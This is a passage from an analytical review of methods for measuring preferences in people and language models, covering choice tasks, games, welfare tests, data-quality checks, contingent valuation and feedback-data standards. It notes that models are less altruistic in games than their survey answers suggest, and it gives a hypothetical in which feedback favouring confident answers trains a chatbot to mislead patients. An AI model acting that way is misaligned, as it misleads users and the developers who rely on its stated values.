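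The fourth question asked which film the model would recommend to a general audience. The resulting rankings correlated with those from the other three questions at only about 0.26 to 0.31. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since a person who loves slow art films may not recommend them to everyone. But a developer who measured only the models' own preferences would predict their recommendations poorly, even after confirming that the preferences stayed similar across three wordings.

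Jee and Shaw suggest that the models might not impose critics' tastes on users in everyday recommendations. This seems plausible when the user specifies a general audience. But a user who only asks for a good film hasn't said whose taste should count, so either ranking might apply.

### Choice tasks and games

Economists have given models tests like those they use with people. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how much the return varies. In one example, the options are 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, or 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 20. All twelve were risk averse, though to different degrees.

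A language model scores each possible next piece of text and converts the scores into probabilities. When it chooses between two options by answering with a single letter, the probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry formula, except that the model first divides the gap between the two scores by a setting called temperature, which controls how random the output is. Researchers can read an open model's scores directly, whereas they have to infer a person's scores from that person's choices.

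Scores can be unstable even when researchers have direct access to them. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option to another position could change its score, and that adding a plainly worse third option could change the strength of preference between the first two. The ranking of the options usually stayed the same, so the changes affected choices mainly when two options had similar scores. A developer could rely on such a test to learn which of two very different investments a model would pick, but the test would be less reliable for estimating how much return the model would give up for lower risk.

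Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared choice tasks with play in games. They gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B fifteen tests of how much they cared about other people's payoffs, inequality and the environment. The models also played three games with a scripted partner whose rule they knew. If inequality and the environment are left out, the researchers' formula for the value of an outcome reduces to

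value = (1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff,

where a measures altruism. In the choice tasks, a was about 0.5 for all three models, which means that they valued the partner's payoff about as much as their own. In every game, it was close to zero.

This difference changes the predicted behavior in one of the games, a public goods game in which each player receives ten tokens per round and decides how many to contribute. If each contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and gives 0.8 to the partner, a player who contributes all ten loses 4 and gives the partner 8. The value of contributing is then −4(1 − a) + 8a, or 12a − 4, which is 2 when a is 0.5 and −4 when a is zero. The choice tasks would therefore predict full contribution, while the estimates from the games would predict none.

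Abels and colleagues tested whether poor planning explained the difference by looking only at the final round, when players have no later rounds to consider. The models still earned more for themselves than their answers to the choice tasks predicted. The models also appeared to care much less about the environment in the games, but that result is harder to interpret. In the shared-resource game, taking less can protect both the resource and the player's own earnings, so a selfish player may look environmentally responsible.

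Behaviour in one game predicted behaviour in another game better than the choice tasks did. In this part of the study, the researchers gave the language models 23 sets of instructions about what to value. A behavioural model fitted to one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the language model followed its instructions perfectly. However, each language model received the same instructions in both games, which would make its behaviour more similar across them. The results without instructions are better evidence about default preferences, but they cover only three language models.

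Abels and colleagues also described each game in only one way. Words such as "player" and "round" could prompt a model to maximise its score, as people often do in board games without being selfish elsewhere. Describing the same payoffs as a decision about a village's water supply would help test this. Without such a test, the results show that altruism in the choice tasks did not carry over to these games, but not whether a model's behaviour in the tasks or in the games is closer to how it would treat people in ordinary use.

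### Preference tests in welfare assessments

Some developers also study models' preferences in case the models have interests that matter morally. Anthropic included a test of task preferences in the Claude 4 system card, its 2025 report on testing the model. The model chose between two tasks at a time, and Anthropic converted the results into Elo scores, which are best known for ranking chess players. Such tests may offer a useful task, such as writing a guide to building a cheap water filter for disaster areas, alongside options like doing nothing or doing anything the model likes.

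The Elo formula is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B) / 400)).

Anthropic set the score for opting out to 0, so a model would choose a task with a score of −200 over opting out about 24 per cent of the time. A model that prefers task A to task B might be willing to do both or might rather do neither, and only a comparison with opting out can distinguish these cases.

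A score below zero has more than one possible explanation. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a model may opt out of a harmful task because of that training, whether or not the task is bad for the model. The score also depends on how the model interprets opting out. If it interprets opting out as doing nothing, a model trained to be helpful may avoid that option for reasons unrelated to how much it favours the task.

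In one set of prompts, *Value Leakage* instead asks a model to rate an activity from 0 to 100 in several ways, including how much it would enjoy the activity and whether it would choose it on a free day. It also tells the model not to answer at random. Using several wordings protects against an odd result from one of them, but the answers are all the same kind of self-report. As with the films, agreement between the answers would be weak evidence of what the model does when it has a job to finish.

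Zhou and Ackerman suggest that their results also matter for model welfare. In people, preferences that motivate behaviour usually come with feelings, so a model whose preferences do not motivate it may lack those feelings. The results are weak evidence about experience in general, because the experiment measured whether a distant reward improved a piece of writing, and a person can enjoy one task more than another without doing it better. A more relevant test would be to let a model leave tasks partway through and check whether it leaves the ones it ranked lowest.

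### Disposition, preference or motive

If a model's rankings reflect only a disposition to answer one kind of question, they should not predict what it does in other tasks. The writing experiment and the gap between choice tasks and games fit this explanation, but the donation advice fits it less well. The explanation could still be partly right, because a model may answer both "Which charity do you prefer?" and "Where should I donate?" from the same learned associations, without aiming to benefit any charity.

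The idea that a model's preferences hold only in certain contexts explains more of the evidence. A model could then favour a charity in both its ranking and its advice, rank films differently for itself and for an audience, and be generous in a survey but selfish in a game. But this explanation could fit almost any pattern after the fact, so it is useful only if researchers say in advance which contexts should agree. For example, they might predict that a model's charity ranking will match its donation advice but not affect the quality of an essay.

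The case that preferences motivate models is the weakest so far. If they did, models would be expected to put more effort into outcomes they prefer, but seven models showed no clear sign of this. The findings on persistence and harmful outcomes are exceptions, though trained refusal could explain the finding on harmful outcomes and perhaps the one on persistence. A more convincing experiment would use only harmless outcomes, rank them by the model's own choices, and measure how long the model keeps working without being told to continue. It should also include the most capable models, since they are better able to connect a distant outcome with what they do now.

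## Which checks find which errors before deployment

Zhou and Ackerman had to test models' writing itself to discover that the models' rankings had little effect on it. Easier checks, such as asking a question twice or letting people call two options equal, found other errors in the cases so far. Each check finds some errors and misses others, so researchers have to choose checks based on the errors they want to find.

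| Check | Error it finds | Error it misses | Cost | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | answers that vary by chance or over time | mistakes people repeat every time | a few per cent more questions | kidney allocation |
| Dominated options | guessing and misread instructions | bias in harder choices | one or two questions | last row of the Holt–Laury list |
| Reordering and rewording | effects of position, labels and phrasing | bias common to every version | several versions and a larger sample | cultural surveys given to language models |
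| An indifference option | preferences that appear only under forced choice | slight preferences behind a neutral answer | fewer answers that rank the options | the Moral Machine |
| A second elicitation method | distortion from one format | distortion that both formats share | a second questionnaire | choices and prices for bets |
| Held-out prediction | a model fitted to chance patterns | bias in all the answers | some data kept out of the fitting | GPT-4o's exchange rates |
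| Prediction of behaviour | a measure unrelated to what people or models do | behaviour in untested settings | a new experiment or a long follow-up | patience tests |
| Tests of measurement invariance | a question that groups understand differently | a misunderstanding common to all groups | related questions and large samples in each group | self-rated risk in Nairobi |
| Outside audit | errors in data, code and exclusions | faults that leave no trace in the data | expert time and access to raw data | the English health-state values |
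| Staged release | harm that appears only in real use | slow harm, or harm that users enjoy | delay, and some harm to early users | the GPT-4o update |

*GPT-4o's exchange rates and the GPT-4o update show what the check missed. In Nairobi, the researchers suspected a lack of invariance but could not confirm it.*

The first six checks compare people's judgements with each other or with simple logic, but not with what the developer is trying to achieve. Suppose a developer asks people to compare chatbot answers to medical questions, and nearly everyone prefers the answer that sounds more confident. They make the same choices a week later, reject an answer with its second half missing, and choose the same answer whichever is shown first. Few call two answers equal. They give confident answers higher marks out of ten, and a reward model predicts 90 per cent of the held-out choices. The data passes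 all six checks, but if the confident answers are wrong more often, training on these choices teaches the chatbot to mislead patients.

The developer can find this problem only by comparing the answers with medical evidence or following up the people who acted on them. The six checks are still worth running first, because they take little effort and a measure full of random error will predict behaviour poorly.

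### How many questions to repeat

A repeat check needs enough questions to give a useful figure. If p is the expected rate of changed answers and e is the margin of error, the number of repeated pairs (one person's two answers to the same question) needed for 95 per cent confidence is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e².

Estimating a 15 per cent rate of changed answers to within 3 percentage points requires a sample of about 545 (n = 3.84 × 0.1275 / 0.0009). That rate corresponds to a response stability of about 92 per cent, because a change can occur when either answer departs from the person's usual one.

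This calculation assumes that every pair comes from a different person. Pairs from the same person tend to be alike, because some people waver often and others hardly ever do. If each person contributes m pairs, and ρ is the correlation between pairs from the same person, the number needed rises to

n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The table uses a ρ of 0.2, an assumed value.

| Repeats per person | Repeated pairs needed | People needed |
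|---|---|---|
| 1 | 545 | 545 |
| 5 | 980 | 196 |
| 10 | 1,524 | 153 |
| 20 | 2,613 | 131 |

Asking each person more repeats reduces the number of people needed, but with this ρ it never falls below about 109.

Repeating 5 per cent of items, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, would produce 545 pairs only in a project with about 10,900 items. With 2,000 items, it would produce 100 pairs and a margin of error of 7 percentage points. Smaller retests are very imprecise. In Beirut, six of the 21 people interviewed twice changed their minds about which of two bad health states was worse, or 29 per cent, give or take about 19 points.

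The choice of which items to repeat also affects the result. People in the kidney surveys almost never changed their answers on easy pairs, so a researcher who repeated only those pairs would wrongly conclude that the whole survey was reliable. Repeating a random sample of items gives a rate of changed answers that describes the whole survey.

A check large enough to describe a dataset can still provide little information about any one person. Someone who changes 15 per cent of their answers has a 44 per cent chance of changing none in five repeats, and someone who changes 30 per cent has a 17 per cent chance.

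### Removing people who fail

Researchers often use these tests to exclude individuals anyway. *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* reviewed 112 choice experiments, surveys in which people choose between options that differ in several features. Twenty-eight included a dominated option, and between 0 and 21 per cent of people chose it. Researchers excluded people for failing this test in 46 per cent of the studies that used it.

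Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, advise caution about deleting answers that seem irrational. They argue that some of these answers may be valid preferences, and that deleting them can bias the sample and reduce statistical power. For example, a patient might choose a clinic with a longer wait and no visible advantage because she suspects that a clinic without a queue is bad. Someone who always picks the cheapest option may care most about price.

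Lancsar and Louviere add that random-utility models may cope with such answers. These models always give a dominated option some chance of being chosen. If its score is 3 lower than the other option's, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will choose it about 5 per cent of the time, so a few failures are normal even among careful people. *Assessing Rationality* compared the observed and expected numbers of failures in 15 questions, and only two questions had significantly more than expected.

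Johnson, Yang and Reed (2019), in *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data*, focus on measuring and reporting validity failures. They built a program that runs up to six tests on a dataset, and collected results from active health researchers. In the 51 studies that allowed at least two tests, the test people failed most often was the stability test, which repeats a question. Only three studies allowed a test for circular preferences, and none showed any.

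Frequent failures on repeated questions are a weak reason to exclude respondents, since careful people also change their answers when two options are almost equally appealing. *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products* points out that answering a repeated question differently does not violate random-utility theory.

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 people, 900 are careful and change 10 per cent of their answers when asked again, while 100 guess and change half of theirs.

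| Treatment of the sample | Careful people kept | Guessers kept | Guessers' share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone | 900 | 100 | 10.0% |
| Remove anyone who changes a repeated answer | 810 | 50 | 5.8% |
| Remove anyone who changes two out of two | 891 | 75 | 7.8% |
| Weight people by their chance of being careful, after one repeat | 900 | 100 | 8.8% |

Removing people after one changed answer halves the number of guessers, but 90 of the 140 people removed are careful. This rule's sensitivity, the share of guessers it catches, is 50 per cent, and its specificity, the share of careful people it keeps, is 90 per cent. *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks* aimed to measure both figures for the two most common tests, using four new surveys. It used a statistical model of people's preferences as its benchmark because researchers do not know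 for certain who guessed.

The case for weighting is that it uses a failed test as evidence without treating it as proof. In the example, someone who changes the repeated answer still has a 64 per cent chance of being careful, and someone who keeps it has a 94 per cent chance. Weighting people by these figures barely reduces the guessers' influence, because one repeat reveals so little. A model can do better by estimating each person's consistency, λ, from all of their answers:

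P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(u_A − u_B))).

The higher λ is, the more reliably a person picks the option with the higher score. If λ is 0, the person chooses at random and their answers do not affect the estimated scores. Everyone stays in the sample, but consistent people have more influence on the result.

Giving more consistent respondents extra influence can itself cause bias. Suppose half of the population is over 70, and their answers get half as much weight because they are less consistent. Their share of the total weight falls from 50 to 33 per cent. Researchers can correct this by estimating each age group's preferences separately and combining the estimates according to each group's share of the population. But if the less consistent people within a group want something different, the group's estimate will still lean towards what the more consistent people want.

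Deletion can distort the mix of people in the same way. In *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*, deleting everyone who chose a dominated option would have removed 8 per cent of nursing students but only 3 per cent of pharmacy students. The researchers kept them all because they thought such answers might reflect legitimate ways of deciding.

*Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?* notes that no standard exists for how many failures make a respondent's data unacceptable. It uses latent class analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of choice, to look for patterns that are informative about preferences. This avoids a fixed pass mark, but researchers still have to decide which patterns are informative.

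Deleting people who fail a check seems justified when there is separate evidence of carelessness, such as finishing a long survey in two minutes. Otherwise, it seems safer to keep everyone, fit the model with and without the people who failed, and publish both results. If the results differ, as some verdicts did when Ghafouri and colleagues filtered raters in PluriHarms, the difference alone does not show which is right.

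### Written instructions and past choices

A second elicitation method is especially useful when either method could guide the same decision. An AI agent acting for someone could follow that person's written instructions or infer what they want from their past choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared these two methods in a study of 267 adults in the United States.

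Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them. One agent, based on Claude Opus 4.5, received the person's choices, and another received the instructions. Both then predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs. People had a reason to write good instructions, because the agents' choices could determine their bonus.

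| Information given to the agent | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 past choices | 74% |

Two past choices were enough to match the instructions people wrote, as long as the choices were not easy ones. Instructions written by Claude did about as well as the choices, so text can convey the necessary information. People apparently struggled to put that information into words. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's.

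The test favours past choices because it measures success by more choices of the same kind. If someone writes "never risk ending up with nothing" and then takes a long shot, Ellis and Huang's measure counts the instruction as a failure, even though the person might still want an agent to follow it. The study also never repeated a question exactly, so it cannot show how close 74 per cent is to the limit set by people's inconsistency.

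People were poor judges of which method worked better for them. Excluding ties, 56 per cent handed their decisions to the agent that predicted them better, which is not clearly different from chance. Letting users pick a method is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

The two agents disagreed on 25 per cent of questions. When Claude had both kinds of information and they conflicted, it followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-5.4. A company's choice of model could therefore affect which version of the person's wishes the agent follows. A developer could instead have the agent ask the user when the two sources conflict, at least for high-stakes decisions.

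A second method can also reveal a disagreement without helping to resolve it. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, Hollinghurst, Banks and colleagues (2016) surveyed 3,469 people in doctors' waiting rooms in England. The researchers described symptoms that implied a cancer risk of 1, 2, 5 or 10 per cent and asked whether people would want a test. They then asked the 88 per cent who said yes to put a price on the test. They had planned this second step in case similar numbers wanted a test at every level of risk, hoping the prices would show how strongly people wanted it.

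The two methods gave different results about when risk mattered. The share of people saying yes to a test clearly rose with risk only for colonoscopy, from 81 to 89 per cent, while the price they gave rose only for a chest X-ray, from £305 to £365 on average, and that result was barely significant. The results may differ partly because only people who had said yes gave a price, which left out those who thought the risk too low to justify a test.

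Some disagreement between formats may come from asking people for more precise answers than they have. In *Validity of Willingness to Pay Measures under Preference Uncertainty*, Braun, Rehdanz and Schmidt (2016) asked Germans what they would pay to have one response to climate change used instead of another. One survey asked for a single amount, while the other asked for an amount people would definitely pay and an amount at which they would definitely refuse. They compared how well the answers fitted people's other opinions and how similar the answers were when people were asked again later, and concluded that the range clearly worked better. Some of this advantage may come from averaging, since the midpoint of two answers usually contains less random error than a single answer.

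### The scope test for environmental damage

Surveys that value environmental damage ask people how much they would pay to prevent harm, including harm to places they will never visit. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in 1989, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) formed a panel of experts to judge whether courts could rely on such surveys. These surveys have had a demanding standard to meet since 1993.

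The panel accepted well-conducted surveys as a starting point for assessing damages, but required their designers to prove that the results were reliable. Among other things, answers had to respond adequately to the size of the damage. Researchers check this with a scope test, in which separate groups value different amounts of the same thing. The groups are separate because a person who sees both amounts may raise the second answer just to seem consistent.

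The panel also recommended a "no answer" option, with a follow-up question to find out whether the person was indifferent, unable to decide or bored. It wanted researchers to compare survey results with real referendums to test whether answers predict behaviour.

In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues report a well-known failure of the scope test. They asked people in two shopping malls what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The median was $25 each time. Exxon, which faced claims for damages, paid for the research, though Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass the test.

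The answers varied widely and each version had fewer than 300 respondents, so the difference between $80 and $88 has a margin of error of about $29. People might have been willing to pay up to $37 more to save a hundred times as many birds, but the result rules out their paying anything close to a hundred times as much.

Critics of these surveys think people state a price for the good feeling of having helped, which depends little on the number of birds. Defenders reply that people may value each additional bird less, or that 2,000 and 200,000 deaths may both seem minor in a very large population. But if people value extra birds so little, it is hard to explain why they would pay $80 for the first 2,000.

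A significant increase is not necessarily a large enough one. Researchers measure its size by the scope elasticity b, assuming that

willingness to pay = k × Q^b,

where Q is the amount protected and k is a constant. An elasticity of 1 means that people would pay twice as much to protect twice as much. With an elasticity of 0.1, protecting a hundred times as much raises the payment by only 58 per cent. The averages for 2,000 and 200,000 birds imply an elasticity of 0.02.

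Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017), in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, reviewed 111 studies and found that 54 per cent failed the scope test. The failure rate was 49 per cent up to 2001 and 59 per cent afterwards, so the panel's standard does not seem to have solved the problem. Of the 21 studies that allowed the calculation, 12 had a scope elasticity below 0.2.

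Researchers still disagree about how large the elasticity should be. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, found that most studies do not provide enough information to judge whether a response is adequate. They criticised one survey because its response was significant but too small. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, replied that this criticism misread their survey.

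### Standards in health research and AI

Health researchers have published guidance on many of the same issues. A 2011 checklist from ISPOR, a professional society for health economics and outcomes research, has an item on whether researchers examined the quality of the responses, including their validity and reliability. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance covers patient-preference studies that medical device makers may choose to submit. Its recommendations include a representative sample, participants who understand the questions, and tests of logic and consistency.

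Johnson and colleagues found that researchers rarely report internal validity, even though most datasets allow several tests of it. *Systematic review and validity assessment of methods used in discrete choice experiments* examined 34 studies of primary healthcare professionals. Ten investigated validity, five did not, and the other 19 were unclear or did not report whether they had.

Strict quality control can also leave outsiders with less information. *Comparing heuristic valuation processes between health state valuation* reports that interviewers for EQ-5D surveys now train until they meet set benchmarks for data quality, so researchers typically no longer report that quality. The benchmarks may well improve the answers, but readers cannot see how many problems remain. Hernandez Alava and colleagues found such problems in England only because they had the individual answers.

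AI developers do not appear to have an agreed standard of this kind for the human feedback they use in training. Some publish part of what such a standard would require. Anthropic reported a test of task preferences in a system card, and OpenAI described its release checks after the GPT-4o update failed. But each company decides what to include, and their documents cover different things. OpenAI's post-mortems do not report how often users would rate the same answer differently if asked again, which is basic information about a training signal.

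A comparable report on feedback data could give how often raters changed their answers when a comparison was repeated, how often they chose a tie, how much swapping the order of the responses changed their choices, and how many raters were removed and why. It could also include a version of the scope test, in which the developer adds one, three or ten factual errors to a correct answer and measures how far the reward model's score falls each time. If ten errors lower the score little more than one does, training on that score would do little to reduce errors beyond the first.
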